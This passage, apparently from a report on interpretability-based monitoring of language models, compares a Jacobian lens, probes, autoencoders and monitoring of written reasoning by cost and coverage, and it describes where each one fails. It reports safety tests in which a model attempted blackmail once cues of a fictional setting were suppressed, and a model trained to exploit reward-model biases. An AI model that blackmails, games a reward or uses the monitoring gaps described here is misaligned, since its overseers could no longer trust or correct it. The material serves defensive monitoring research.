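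For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

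About 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. To test whether this small share is special, the researchers located the unspoken intermediate concept in 90 prompts without using the lens. They split its representation into the part that the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, and swapping the rest did so in 28%. When they also stopped the rest from altering the readable part in later layers, the 28% fell to 6%.

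Other kinds of processing bypass the lens. While the model processed a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then named French as the language of the passage, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might likewise not show up in the lens.

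The lens has had some success in safety tests. In a blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13. In a model trained to satisfy the supposed biases of reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, where the logit lens showed neither. These results show that the lens can reveal concealed information, but they don't show how often it misses some.

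The lens also has no single entry for concepts that take several tokens to name. It lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Some of the lists make no sense to the researchers.

### Written reasoning

Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any computation it doesn't write down, but there is some evidence from models' internals that they rely on what they write. When researchers suppressed the strongest word directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its maths performance fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly.

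### Cost, coverage and assurance

The compute figures in the table are for a model with 8 billion parameters. Those for the Jacobian lens are also based on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a complete list of words at 25 layers. Looking for only a few chosen words takes about as little compute as a probe.

| Method | Extra cost per token | What it covers | Kind of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution | Many runs with altered parameters | Differences from a trusted set | Alarm with a measurable error rate |
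| Compact proof | None once the proof exists | Every input to a very small model | Guaranteed average accuracy |
| Mechanistic estimate | None once computed | A defined range of inputs, so far for random networks | Estimated average or failure rate |
| Probe | About one two-millionth of a forward pass | One chosen property | Correlation with labelled examples |
| Natural language autoencoder | About 500 generated tokens | 60–80% of the variation at one layer | Hypotheses that need checking |
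| Jacobian lens | About two thirds of a forward pass | At most 10% of the variation at a layer | Partial reading, with causal evidence on some tasks |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Reading one more token | What the model writes down | Evidence if the text reflects the computation |

The coverage figures for the autoencoder and the lens are not directly comparable, because the autoencoder uses an entire language model to reconstruct the activity, while the lens figure includes only what a few word directions can reproduce.

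Methods can be combined. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation-based detector that needs little compute on every output, then a more compute-intensive detector on whatever the first one flags. Suppose a service produces a million outputs, ten of them anomalous. If the first detector flags 5% of the normal outputs, the second examines about 50,000. If the second wrongly flags 1% of those, about 500 false alarms remain, few enough for people to investigate with attribution graphs or other tools. But the second detector never examines anomalies that the first one misses.
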